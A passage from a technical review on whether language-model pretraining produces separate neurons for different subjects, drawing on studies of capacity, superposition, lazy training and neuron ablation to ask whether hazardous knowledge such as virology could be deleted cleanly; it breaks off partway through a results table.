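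The evidence is weaker for these pairs than for single domains. Adding the pair coefficients raised the median share of variation explained across benchmarks only from 90.6% to 91.2%, and slightly lowered the mean. There are 28 possible pairs, but two differences accounted for 95% of the variation among the training mixtures. One was the share of code, which is in both of the strongest pairs. As a check, the researchers refitted the law using only 30 models from a project that had deliberately removed certain kinds of data. This gave a similar value for the question-and-answer and web pair, which doesn't involve code.

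Hamidieh and colleagues describe their coefficients as associations because they mostly compared existing models instead of changing the data themselves. In their one set of controlled experiments, they used the γ values to design a mixture that should work well and one that should work badly for each of three benchmarks, then trained small models on both and on an evenly balanced mixture. The table shows the loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and IFEval tests following instructions.

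| Model size | Benchmark | Balanced | Predicted best | Predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | HumanEval | 1.268 | 1.110 | 1.503 |
| 30 million | GSM8K | 1.818 | 1.779 | 1.935 |
| 30 million | IFEval | 1.451 | 1.513 | 1.551 |
| 150 million | HumanEval | 0.868 | 0.721 | 1.058 |
| 150 million | GSM8K | 1.643 | 1.402 | 1.591 |
| 150 million | IFEval | 1.366 | 1.324 | 1.365 |

The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst in all six comparisons, though the balanced mixture did better than the predicted best in one and worse than the predicted worst in two. These experiments support the γ values, at least for small models, but they don't test σ. The best mixture for HumanEval was 50% mathematics and 40% code, and its success could be the sum of two separate benefits. Testing the interaction would require models trained with code alone, mathematics alone, both, and neither.

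To check whether domains help each other simply because their texts are similar, the researchers also compared the average embeddings of 5,000 documents from each domain. Code had a similarity of 0.31 with both science and mathematics. Books and general web text were more similar, at 0.50, but showed no synergy. Topic similarity therefore seems to be a poor guide to which subjects help each other.

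### What the range condition should apply to

Synergy between two subjects doesn't prove that they use the same units. Mathematics might help a model write code because both use the same neurons, or because learning one makes it easier to develop separate neurons for the other. Only ablation can show whether the neurons a model uses for code are also used for mathematics. Still, the results make it risky to treat subjects as the variables in the range condition.

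In the theory, the variables are whatever the network has to represent, which for a language model means whatever helps predict the next token. The topic of the page is only part of that. Keeping track of a changing quantity, for example, helps predict both a computer program and the solution to an algebra problem. Suppose code and mathematics each appear in 20% of documents and appear together in 5%, as in case (b). The range condition, applied to the topics, favors separate units. But if both subjects always need the tracking skill, it is useful in the 35% of documents that contain at least one of them, and learning it twice would bring little benefit. The model could have separate units for recognizing code and mathematics and still use the same units for much of the processing in both. Deleting all the units that matter for code would then damage mathematics too.

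Two subjects can be distinct as topics and still draw on the same skills, so the range condition should be applied to the skills and individual facts that each token calls for. Whether hazardous knowledge gets its own units may therefore depend on what makes it dangerous. Facts about a particular virus may be useful almost nowhere else, so they have a better chance of getting their own units. Writing exploits draws on the same skills as ordinary debugging, so the range condition gives little reason to expect separate units for it. Testing the condition properly would require labels for the facts and skills at each token, but WebOrganizer and Essential-Web label whole pages, mainly by subject and style.

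## Does pretraining leave models short of capacity, and does shortage separate units or mix them?

The range condition assumes that a network has neurons to spare. Whether a language model has spare neurons depends on its capacity (how much it can store and compute) and on the amount of training text.

### From 20 tokens per parameter to thousands

A developer with a fixed computing budget can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best balance by training over 400 models, the largest with more than 16 billion parameters. They fitted the results with the standard scaling law, in which one part of the loss shrinks with more parameters (N) and another with more training tokens (D). Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so doubling N with the same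 compute means halving D. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that because the two parts of the loss shrink at similar rates, the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant at about 20 for every budget.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used as much training compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

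A compute-optimal model has the lowest loss for its training compute, but the developer also pays every time someone uses it. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers now train them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, a practice called overtraining. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that overtraining is the better use of the combined training and inference budget when a model will attempt each question many times.

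In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) collected the published figures for 257 pretrained models. The median dense model with 1 to 10 billion parameters had 1,040 training tokens per parameter, compared with about 6,800 for smaller models and 210 for models with 10 to 100 billion parameters.

They also trained their own models, with up to 778 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law that shows whether parameters or text limits a model. For an ordinary transformer that sees each text once, it is

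L = 0.5 + (X^3.75 + Y^3.75)^(1/3.75),  X = 1.75/n^0.112,  Y = 1.40/d^0.126

where n is the number of parameters in hundreds of millions and d is the number of tokens in tens of billions. X is the loss due to limited capacity and Y is the loss due to limited data. Because of the large exponent, the bigger of the two mostly determines the result. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, X is 0.84 and Y is 0.75, and cutting X by 1% would lower the combined term by 0.60%, compared with 0.40% for Y. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens, those figures are 0.89% and 0.11%. This stretches the law far beyond the sizes used to fit it, but it suggests that capacity is the main limit on overtrained models.

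### How much a parameter can store

Researchers have also measured capacity directly, by counting how many bits a model can memorize. The two best-known estimates are 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter.

The lower estimate comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024). They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and wrote the facts out in varied English sentences. Each person's facts, excluding the name, contain about 48 bits of information. They trained language models of many sizes on these biographies and calculated the minimum information each model would need to reach its measured accuracy. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters can hold the details of roughly 4 million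 people. When each fact appeared only 100 times, storage fell to 1 bit per parameter.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got the higher estimate by training models on random sequences of tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits (11 per token), and no pattern in one sequence could help predict another. They measured how many bits the trained model's predictions saved when encoding the sequences. As they added sequences, the total saved rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

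The two experiments measured different things, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes the higher figure as a refinement of the lower one. Morris and colleagues counted any improvement in prediction, however small, on strings that the model only had to continue. Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model could connect to a name across many wordings, and other work by the same researchers found that models could use such facts to answer questions. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn some English. These differences probably explain much of the gap, though no experiment has isolated the cause. The kind of data clearly matters, because *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method on random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

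### Two worked examples

The table applies both estimates to Chinchilla and to Olmo 3 7B, a recent open model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens, plus 150 billion in later stages of pretraining.

The calculation also depends on the amount of information in the text. Huang and colleagues trained a model with 778 million parameters whose loss on new text was 2.04 nats, or 2.95 bits, per token. The model could not predict this information from general patterns and would have to memorize it. Larger models predict better, so the table assumes 2 bits per token.

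| | Chinchilla | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 7 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 6.08 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 869 |
| Capacity at 2 bits per parameter | 140 billion bits | 14 billion bits |
| Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | 252 billion bits | 25 billion bits |
| Information to memorize | 2.8 trillion bits | 12.2 trillion bits |
| Information divided by capacity | 11 to 20 | 480 to 870 |

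Neither model could memorize more than a small fraction of its training text. Some of Olmo's tokens may be repeats, but even if every text appeared four times, the unique text would still be at least 120 times the model's capacity. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists a more extreme case, Qwen 3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 per parameter.

But most of that text isn't worth memorizing, because the exact wording of one web page rarely helps predict another. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less knowledge than the 14 billion bits a 7-billion-parameter model could hold at 2 bits per parameter. Such a model could in principle store any single academic subject many times over, but not nearly everything on the web. In practice it would store less, because few facts come up 1,000 times and junk text displaces knowledge, especially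 rare facts.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text and found that performance on new text began to improve only once the training data exceeded the model's capacity. One explanation they offer is that a model that can't memorize each example has to save space by sharing information between examples. If so, a shortage of capacity pushes a model toward reusing what it learns, at least across documents. Whether it also makes different subjects share units depends on which resource is short.

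### When connections are scarce

In Béna and Goodman's two-module networks, tight limits on resources made each module specialize in its own digit. The modules also had to cooperate, because the network had to report one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. The solution that uses the fewest resources is for each module to recognize its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

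They measured specialization in three ways: by training a probe to read each digit from each module, by switching off a module, and by checking how strongly a module's activity depended on each digit. They also calculated a standard measure of how separate the modules' wiring is,

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

where p is the fraction of possible connections between the modules that exist. Q is 0 when every neuron connects to every other, and approaches 0.5 as the connections between modules disappear. Researchers would usually call a network with a Q above 0.4 very modular, but specialization was still weak at that level. With 25 neurons per module, a Q of 0.4 means that about 69 of the 625 possible connections exist in each direction, so about 89% are missing.

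Specialization also increased when all output had to pass through a layer of just five neurons, and when the two modules had to recognize different sets of letters instead of the same ten digits. When each module saw only its own digit, the most important resource was the number of connections, but when both modules saw both digits, it was the size of the modules.

### When width is scarce

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a different shortage and got what looks like the opposite result. Their network has to compress n features into a vector h with only m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then recover them:

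h = Wx,  x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the features' values, x̂ lists the recovered values, and each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. The loss is the average of

Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, or how much an error in that feature costs. In a language model, an important feature would be one that often makes a large difference to the next token.

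In one demonstration, the network had two dimensions in which to represent five features of differing importance. When all the features were usually active, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the other three. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it represented four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was inactive 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions arranged like the corners of a regular pentagon.

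The pentagon shows why it is worthwhile for features to share dimensions when they are rarely active. Neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature has a value of 1, the readings for its two neighbors are cos 72° = 0.31 and those for the other two features are cos 144° = −0.81. The ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, and a bias of −0.31 removes the neighbors' false readings. The bias also lowers the active feature's reading to 0.69, which slightly longer vectors would correct. The arrangement works well only if one feature is active at a time. If each of the five features is independently active 10% of the time, two or more are active together in 8% of cases. If each is active 20% of the time, this rises to 26%.

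Such sharing makes deletion less precise. Removing the first feature's direction from h would remove 10% of the squared length of each neighbor's vector and 65% of each of the other two. The problem is much smaller in a wide network, because two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters typically have a width of about 4,096, which gives an overlap of about 0.02%. If a subject used 200 random directions, deleting them all would remove about 5% of the squared length of every other feature's vector.

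These results are about directions and apply less directly to neurons. If a layer has more features than neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron. But mixed neurons don't prove that width is scarce. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that neurons can respond to several features even when the features' directions don't overlap.

### Do the two findings conflict?

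Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the two kinds of shortage. If connections are scarce, one part of the network can't easily use information from a distant part, so each part does the work for which it already has the input. If width is scarce, reserving a dimension for something that is usually absent leaves less room for everything else.

A dense transformer has the second kind of shortage but hardly any of the first. Every neuron in a layer can read from the same vector and add to it, so information has no boundary to cross. Ordinary pretraining therefore has no close counterpart to the clearest route to specialization in Béna and Goodman's experiments, which was to remove nearly all the connections between two parts that receive different inputs. Mixture-of-experts models come closer to having separate modules.

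This doesn't explain everything, because module size is a kind of width, and small modules also specialized when both saw both digits. Two further differences may account for that result.

The two studies differ in how much capacity the whole network had. Neither of the digit-recognition modules could recognize both digits alone, but together they could, so dividing the work solved the problem. In the toy models of superposition, there are more features than dimensions in total, so no division could give each feature its own dimension. The studies also looked at different scales. A module that specializes in one digit still has to distinguish ten possible values with its 25 neurons and may well mix those values within single neurons, so a network could have specialized modules made of unspecialized neurons.

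The other difference is how often the tasks are active. Béna and Goodman's networks usually received both digits from the start, and when features are always active, the toy models don't share dimensions either. In another version, the digits appeared at random times. When only one digit was visible, the other module began to represent it too, and did so faster in networks with more connections. This evidence is indirect, because Béna and Goodman measured which information a module contains, not whether the network needs it there. But it fits the idea that units don't stay reserved for an absent task.

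Web text resembles the case that favors sharing. Most documents have nothing to do with virology, so units that handled only virology would be idle almost all the time. In the theory of superposition that Shi and colleagues review, the width needed to recover features depends mainly on how many are active at once, and grows only slowly with the number that exist. A language model can therefore represent many rare subjects in overlapping directions, provided that few come up together. An experiment that varied width, connections and rarity separately in one network would test this explanation directly.

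### Signs of crowding in real language models

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looked for evidence that language models crowd their features together. They began with a version of the toy model in which some features occur more often than others, and adjusted the training so that the network used either little superposition or a lot.

With little superposition, the network gave the most frequent features their own directions and ignored the rest, so nearly all the loss came from ignored features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α > 1, the loss should fall roughly as 1/m^(α−1) as the width m grows. With strong superposition, the network represented every feature, and the loss came from overlaps between them. The average squared overlap is about 1/m, so doubling the width halved the loss. This held for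 many frequency patterns, unless a few features were far more common than the others.

The researchers then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and studied the matrix that turns a model's final vector into a prediction. This matrix contains one direction per token, so more than 50,000 directions have to fit into at most a few thousand dimensions. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m, as the toy model predicts.

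To compare the losses, they fitted

L = C/m^a + L₀

where L₀ is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on the model's size. The exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, which means that doubling the width leaves about 53% of the part that does depend on size. From the published results for Chinchilla they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. Tokens in ordinary text have an α close to 1, so a toy model with little superposition would predict an exponent near zero. Within this family of models, the data clearly favor strong superposition.

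A matching exponent does not identify the mechanism, because other mechanisms can produce the same exponent. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier model in which loss also falls as 1/m, but there it falls because many units do the same job with independent errors, and averaging over more units cancels more of the noise. They consider that model less relevant because it mainly describes networks with excess capacity. Their own account covers the loss from representing tokens but not the loss from the processing in a model's layers, which they have to assume shrinks at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues' survey reserves the strongest claims about a feature for experiments that intervene on it and measure how behavior changes. Liu and colleagues controlled superposition only in their toy model and did not vary it in the language models.

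Even if their explanation is right, it concerns the directions of tokens at the model's output. It is good evidence that width is scarce there, but it doesn't show that biology and law share neurons in the middle layers, where a model does most of its processing of a text's content.

### Features that occur together

In the toy models described so far, overlap between features is a nuisance that the network has to limit. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that it can be useful when features tend to occur together. They took passages from Wikipedia, recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each, and trained an autoencoder to compress and recover these lists. The recovered value of word i is

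x̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

where wᵢ is the direction for word i. The sum is the interference from other words. If words occur independently, the sum is noise. But a passage containing "December" is more likely than most to contain "Christmas", so if their directions overlap, the presence of one provides useful evidence for the other.

The directions overlapped more when the network had fewer dimensions. With 200 dimensions for the 10,000 words, related words, such as sports terms or proper names, clustered together. With 800, the clusters were weaker. In a smaller test, the network had to encode 12 features whose correlations formed a circle, like the months of the year. With fewer than 6 dimensions, it arranged them in a ring, with features that often occurred together placed close to each other. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it placed them in opposing pairs and used the ReLU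 to remove interference. With 12, each feature had its own direction and the ring disappeared.

Weight decay, which is standard in pretraining, brought the clusters back at larger widths. Keeping 10,000 words distinct by filtering out interference requires weights whose squares sum to about 10,000. If a few broad patterns explain most of the variation between passages, a network with m dimensions can use those patterns with weights whose squares sum to only about m. Liu and colleagues found that weight decay reduced superposition, but the features in their toy model occurred independently, so overlap had no benefit to offset the interference it caused.

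For hazardous knowledge, overlap between correlated features matters more than crowding in general. Random crowding spreads overlap thinly across thousands of unrelated features, which a developer could probably tolerate when deleting a few directions. Correlation concentrates the overlap among related features, and features of dangerous virology occur mostly alongside those of ordinary biology. If a virology direction and a biology direction were 60 degrees apart, deleting the first would remove 25% of the squared length of the second, about 1,000 times as much as for two random directions in a model with a width of 4,096. Prieto and colleagues found their clusters in an autoencoder trained on lists of words, and they cite earlier studies that found similar clusters in language models. None of this work measures the angle between hazardous and harmless biology, which determines how much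 deleting one would damage the other.

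## Does large-scale pretraining reshape a model's internal features?

The range condition and the research on superposition both concern features that training has fitted to the data. They would therefore be little help in understanding a language model trained in the lazy regime, where hidden features stay close to their random initial values.

### Two ways to fit the data

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave the regime its name. They compare a network f with its linearization around its initial weights θ₀:

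f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) has one entry per weight, which measures how much the output for input x changes when that weight changes slightly. Every network stays close to its linearization for the first few steps, and training is called lazy if the network stays close until training ends. In lazy training, the gradient's entries act as fixed features set by the random initial weights, and training only chooses how much of each to use.

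A wide network can change its output without any single neuron changing noticeably, because many tiny changes add up. If 10,000 neurons each have an output weight of 0.01, and each changes its activity by 0.01 in the helpful direction, the output changes by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.

In the feature-learning regime, hidden activations change by an amount that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, derive the typical change for hidden layers of width n. With plain gradient descent, the kind of loss used in pretraining and a learning rate proportional to 1/nᵃ, it is

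‖Δh‖ ∝ n^(1/2 − a), for a between 1/2 and 1

If a = 1, making a network 16 times as wide cuts the change in its hidden activations to a quarter, so a very wide network is lazy. If a = 1/2, the change is the same size at every width.

Neurons in a lazy network can differ in what they respond to, but those differences come from initialization. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) compares lazy networks with feature-learning ones on judging whether two symbols are the same. With feature learning, neurons developed matching or opposite weights for the two symbols, which allowed the network to compare symbols it had never seen. In the lazy network, the hidden weights barely changed, no such structure formed, and the network needed a large amount of data to learn the task. A lazy language model would likewise be unable to reorganize its neurons around virology.

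### What puts a network in one regime or the other

Multiplying a network's output by 100 means its weights need to move only about a hundredth as far to produce the same change in output. Chizat and colleagues prove that scaling up the output enough makes almost any model lazy, meaning its weights barely move during training, if its output starts near zero. Laziness therefore isn't limited to wide networks. In a small example in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a multiplier of 30 was enough to make the model lazy.

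Larger initial weights have a similar effect. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling every initial weight is equivalent to quadrupling the output multiplier, provided the initial output stays small. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that, for very wide networks, the regime depends on initialization scale, learning rate and width together.

Most developers of large models use the standard parametrization, which scales the random initial weights to each layer's width and applies a single learning rate to the whole model. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) showed that feature learning disappears under this scheme as width goes to infinity. In theory, the learning rate for a network of width n could be at most about 1/n, because a larger rate would make the outputs grow without limit as width increased. In practice, the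 best learning rate often falls more slowly with width, at around 1/√n, and training remains stable.

Haas and colleagues trace the discrepancy to the loss. With squared error, the gradient explodes when the output does. Pretraining uses cross-entropy, the loss L defined at the start. Its gradient for each possible token is the predicted probability, minus 1 if that token is the right one. This gradient can't exceed 1 in size however large the outputs become, so training still works at higher learning rates and the hidden layers keep learning features.

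Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, also helps hidden layers keep changing at large widths, even with a learning rate of 1/n, because it roughly normalizes each weight's gradient. Learning in the input layer, which turns tokens into vectors, still fades as width grows. The learning-rate predictions held up well in GPT-style models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

### Maximal update parametrization

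The 2020 paper also proposed a remedy, maximal update parametrization (muP), which scales each layer's learning so that its features change by a similar amount at any width. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) extended it to Adam. In a common version, a developer who makes a model m times as wide divides both the hidden layers' learning rate and the final output by m. muP is useful in practice because settings tuned on a small model stay close to optimal on a large one. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that many openly documented language models have used variants of muP.

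Kosson and colleagues tested whether muP works for the reason usually given. During the pretraining of LLaMA-style models, they measured

‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = r × ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖

The left side is the fraction by which one update changes a layer's output, and ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖ is the fraction by which it changes the layer's weights. The factor r measures how much more closely the update lines up with the layer's inputs than the existing weights do. muP is based on the assumption that r grows with the square root of the width, but this was true only briefly. In both narrow and wide models, r soon fell to about 1, and for the rest of training weight decay kept the relative change in representations similar across widths.

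Haas and colleagues concluded that the alignment assumptions hold reasonably well, but they measured changes accumulated over about 2,000 batches and used a different measure of size. The two groups disagree about why training settings transfer between widths, but both found that hidden representations keep changing in wide models.

### Depth and CompleteP

Depth raises a separate problem. Some parametrizations shrink what each attention or MLP block adds to a token's vector h, according to the number of layers, L:

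h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + L^(−α) F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

*Tensor Programs VI* (2023) favored α = 0.5. In *Don't be lazy* (2025), Dey, Zhang and colleagues argue for α = 1, which they call CompleteP, because smaller values leave the blocks of a deep model lazy.

The toy example has blocks that multiply their input by one weight, W₁, and then by another, W₂. For the whole network to change by a stable amount, each weight has to change by about L^(α−1). Changing either weight alone then alters the block's contribution by about L^(−α) × L^(α−1) = 1/L. Changing both together adds an extra effect of about L^(−α) × L^(2α−2) = L^(α−2), which is L^(α−1) times the effect of changing one alone. With L = 100 layers and α = 0.5, this ratio is a tenth, and it keeps shrinking as layers are added, but with α = 1 it stays the same.

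The joint effect could matter for specialization, because a neuron's input and output weights have to change in a coordinated way for it to represent a new subject.

This laziness is milder than that of a network whose features never change. Yao, Wu and Gao (2025) prove in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* that features still evolve in extremely deep networks with α = 0.5 and one layer per block. Each block contributes a small change, and the changes accumulate.

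Dey and colleagues measured how much compute each method needs to match muP, which doesn't adjust for depth. Their models had 1.5 billion parameters (excluding token embeddings) and were trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The table gives the percentage of compute added or saved relative to muP for two model shapes, one with the best ratio of width to depth and one that is very deep.

| Method | Loss, 32 layers | Compute | Loss, 179 layers | Compute |
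|---|---|---|---|---|
| muP | 2.302 | baseline | 2.386 | baseline |
| α = 0.5 | 2.326 | +19.6% | 2.417 | +23.7% |
| CompleteP (α = 1) | 2.286 | −11.8% | 2.330 | −34.4% |

Laziness may not explain all of this, and Dey and colleagues offer incomplete feature learning as one possible explanation. They chose the settings on a two-layer model, and the best settings shift with depth under both muP and α = 0.5, so those deeper models were probably less well tuned. CompleteP also did best at 200 tokens per parameter, which is closer to current practice, but with 300 million parameters and the best shape, its loss was only 0.012 lower than with α = 0.5.

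### Measurements from pretraining

Few studies have directly measured how far language models move from initialization during pretraining, and the clearest evidence comes from small models. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' weights and hidden activations with their initial values. Its main experiments used GPT models with 124 million parameters, trained on web text with six optimizers. After 5,000 steps, both weights and activations had moved far from initialization under every optimizer, so the models were not in the lazy regime, where both stay close to their initial values.

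*Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that training changed the layers of a GPT-2-style model unevenly. The spread of attention weights grew quickly in the lower layers early in training, and more slowly and by less in the higher layers.

Features may also stabilize before training ends. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked a vision transformer's tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. The kernel changed sharply at first, then stabilized within 50 to 200 epochs of an 800-epoch run. The result is based on ten data points, and a language model trained mostly on text it has not seen before may behave differently.

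Earlier evidence comes from comparing models of different widths. If feature learning faded with width, wide models would stay closer to their random initialization than narrow ones. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained muP networks of many widths, including transformers on Wikipedia text. Sufficiently wide models agreed in their losses, token-level predictions, attention patterns and feature kernels, which record how similarly a layer represents each pair of inputs. Narrower language models diverged from wider ones later in training, and close agreement over a single pass through the Wikipedia data required a width of about 4,000.

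This supports feature learning at realistic widths but provides little information about single neurons. Rotating a layer's activations leaves its feature kernel unchanged, so a model with a neuron for each subject could have the same kernel as one that spreads every subject across all its neurons.

### Why fine-tuning is different

A pretrained model already has useful features, so further training may not need to change them much. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) found that attention weights changed less during language learning in models first trained on synthetic grammars or music than in models that started from random weights.

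Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether fine-tuning is lazy around the pretrained weights. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class, presenting each task as a blank to fill in, for instance with "great" or "terrible" for a film review. They then compared the result with a method that uses only the fixed gradients of the pretrained model:

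K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The tangent kernel, taken at the pretrained weights, consistently came close to the accuracy of fine-tuning on 12 of the tasks. With 16 examples per class, for example, it scored 88.3% on film reviews, compared with 89.0% for fine-tuning. It did much worse at sorting questions by type (56.0% against 80.3%), where the prompt was just a colon and gave little indication of the task.

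Malladi and colleagues also checked whether the linearized model recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning and whether the kernel stayed roughly the same, because matching accuracy doesn't prove that fine-tuning was lazy. Eight tasks met all the criteria. The thresholds were fairly loose and chosen by hand, and the experiments covered one small model and little data. In more recent work on large language models, *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that the kernel changes during fine-tuning but its direction stays very stable. The paper interprets this as the model mainly amplifying features it already has.

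This is a problem for a developer who trains a model normally and then hopes to move virology into separate neurons with a little fine-tuning. If pretraining has produced features that serve both virology and ordinary biology, near-lazy fine-tuning will mostly adjust how strongly those features affect the output. The model might stop answering questions about virology while its neurons remain as mixed as before.

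Fine-tuning doesn't have to be lazy, however. On a news classification task, the pretrained kernel performed well, but the best learning rate for fine-tuning with Adam was high enough to take the model out of the lazy regime. Longer training at high learning rates, with an added penalty on shared units, might separate subjects after pretraining. But it would take more compute than finding and deleting units, and could damage knowledge the developer wants to keep.

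### Learned features can be shared

Feature learning is necessary but not sufficient for the data to shape specialization. In the same-or-different task, the network that learned features developed neurons that compare any two symbols, rather than separate neurons for each symbol, which is why it could handle new symbols. Feature learning also produced the overlapping directions in the toy models of superposition.

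The optimizer comparison by Zhang and colleagues suggests that good performance doesn't require a particular internal arrangement either. The models' hidden activations became less alike during training, yet their losses differed by a nearly constant amount across the validation text (about 0.07 between Adam and Muon). Some of that internal difference could be the same features arranged across different neurons, but the arrangement is what matters to someone deleting neurons.

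Pretraining may favor shared features for the same reason the symbol task does. For example, a model could learn one set of features for how proteins bind and use it for vaccines, enzymes and dangerous viruses alike. Pretraining would then have thoroughly reshaped the model's features to fit its data without producing any units specific to dangerous viruses.

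## What specialization is found inside trained dense models?

Large-scale pretraining only partly meets the conditions for separate units, so theory doesn't firmly predict what a trained model contains. Two August 2026 studies of trained dense models seem to disagree. Han and colleagues found largely separate neurons for different kinds of thinking. Armstrong and colleagues found separate neurons for languages and code, but almost no separation between academic subjects.

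### Earlier evidence from T5

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) looked for functional groups of neurons in T5, a dense language model. They built 576 yes-or-no tests of three types: telling apart two meanings of a word, telling true factual statements from false ones, and standard language tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. For each test, they scored each neuron by how well its highest activation on a text predicted the right answer. The top-scoring 1% of neurons in a layer overlapped much more between tests of the same type than between tests of different types, though some neurons scored well on both the factual tests and the standard language tasks.

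Zhang and colleagues then divided T5's neurons into groups that tend to be active together. Adding noise to about 3% of the groups, chosen for their role in four language tasks, cut average accuracy by nearly 30%, to about the level of guessing. But the noise also hurt performance on five other language tasks that were not used to choose the groups, and they did not check whether the model could still recognize facts or word meanings. The experiment therefore found neurons that many language tasks need, but did not show that other abilities survive when those neurons are disrupted. The groups took on their roles after about 15% of training, while single neurons took about 75%.

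### Separate neurons for different kinds of thinking

Han and colleagues tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each domain matches a network in the human brain.

Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are two versions of a problem that differ in one detail and have different answers. For example, "the keys on the table" takes "are", and "the key on the table" takes "is". Other pairs change one number in a sum, or replace a rubber duck dropped in water with an iron chain. The researchers kept a task for a model only if it got both versions right in at least 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%.

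To find the neurons behind each answer, they used attribution patching, which gives neuron i the score

aᵢ = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) × ∂M/∂zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the neuron's activation on the original problem, zᵢ′ is its activation on the alternative, and M is the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and raising it by 1 would widen the gap by 0.1. Its score is 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. A neuron scores zero if it distinguishes plural from singular but doesn't influence the model's choice of verb. The score estimates how much the gap would change if the neuron's activation on one problem were replaced with its activation on the other, and one calculation gives the scores for every neuron in the model.

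The researchers took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, which means that a task shared about 23% of its neurons with another task in its domain and about 6% with a task outside it. The separation is far from complete, because two random sets of this size would have an overlap of only 0.05%.

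Attribution only estimates a neuron's effect, so the researchers also intervened directly. They took the top neurons for one task, ran the model on a different task, and replaced those neurons' activations with their values from the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain, and by 2.5 when they were not.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop within domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
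|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
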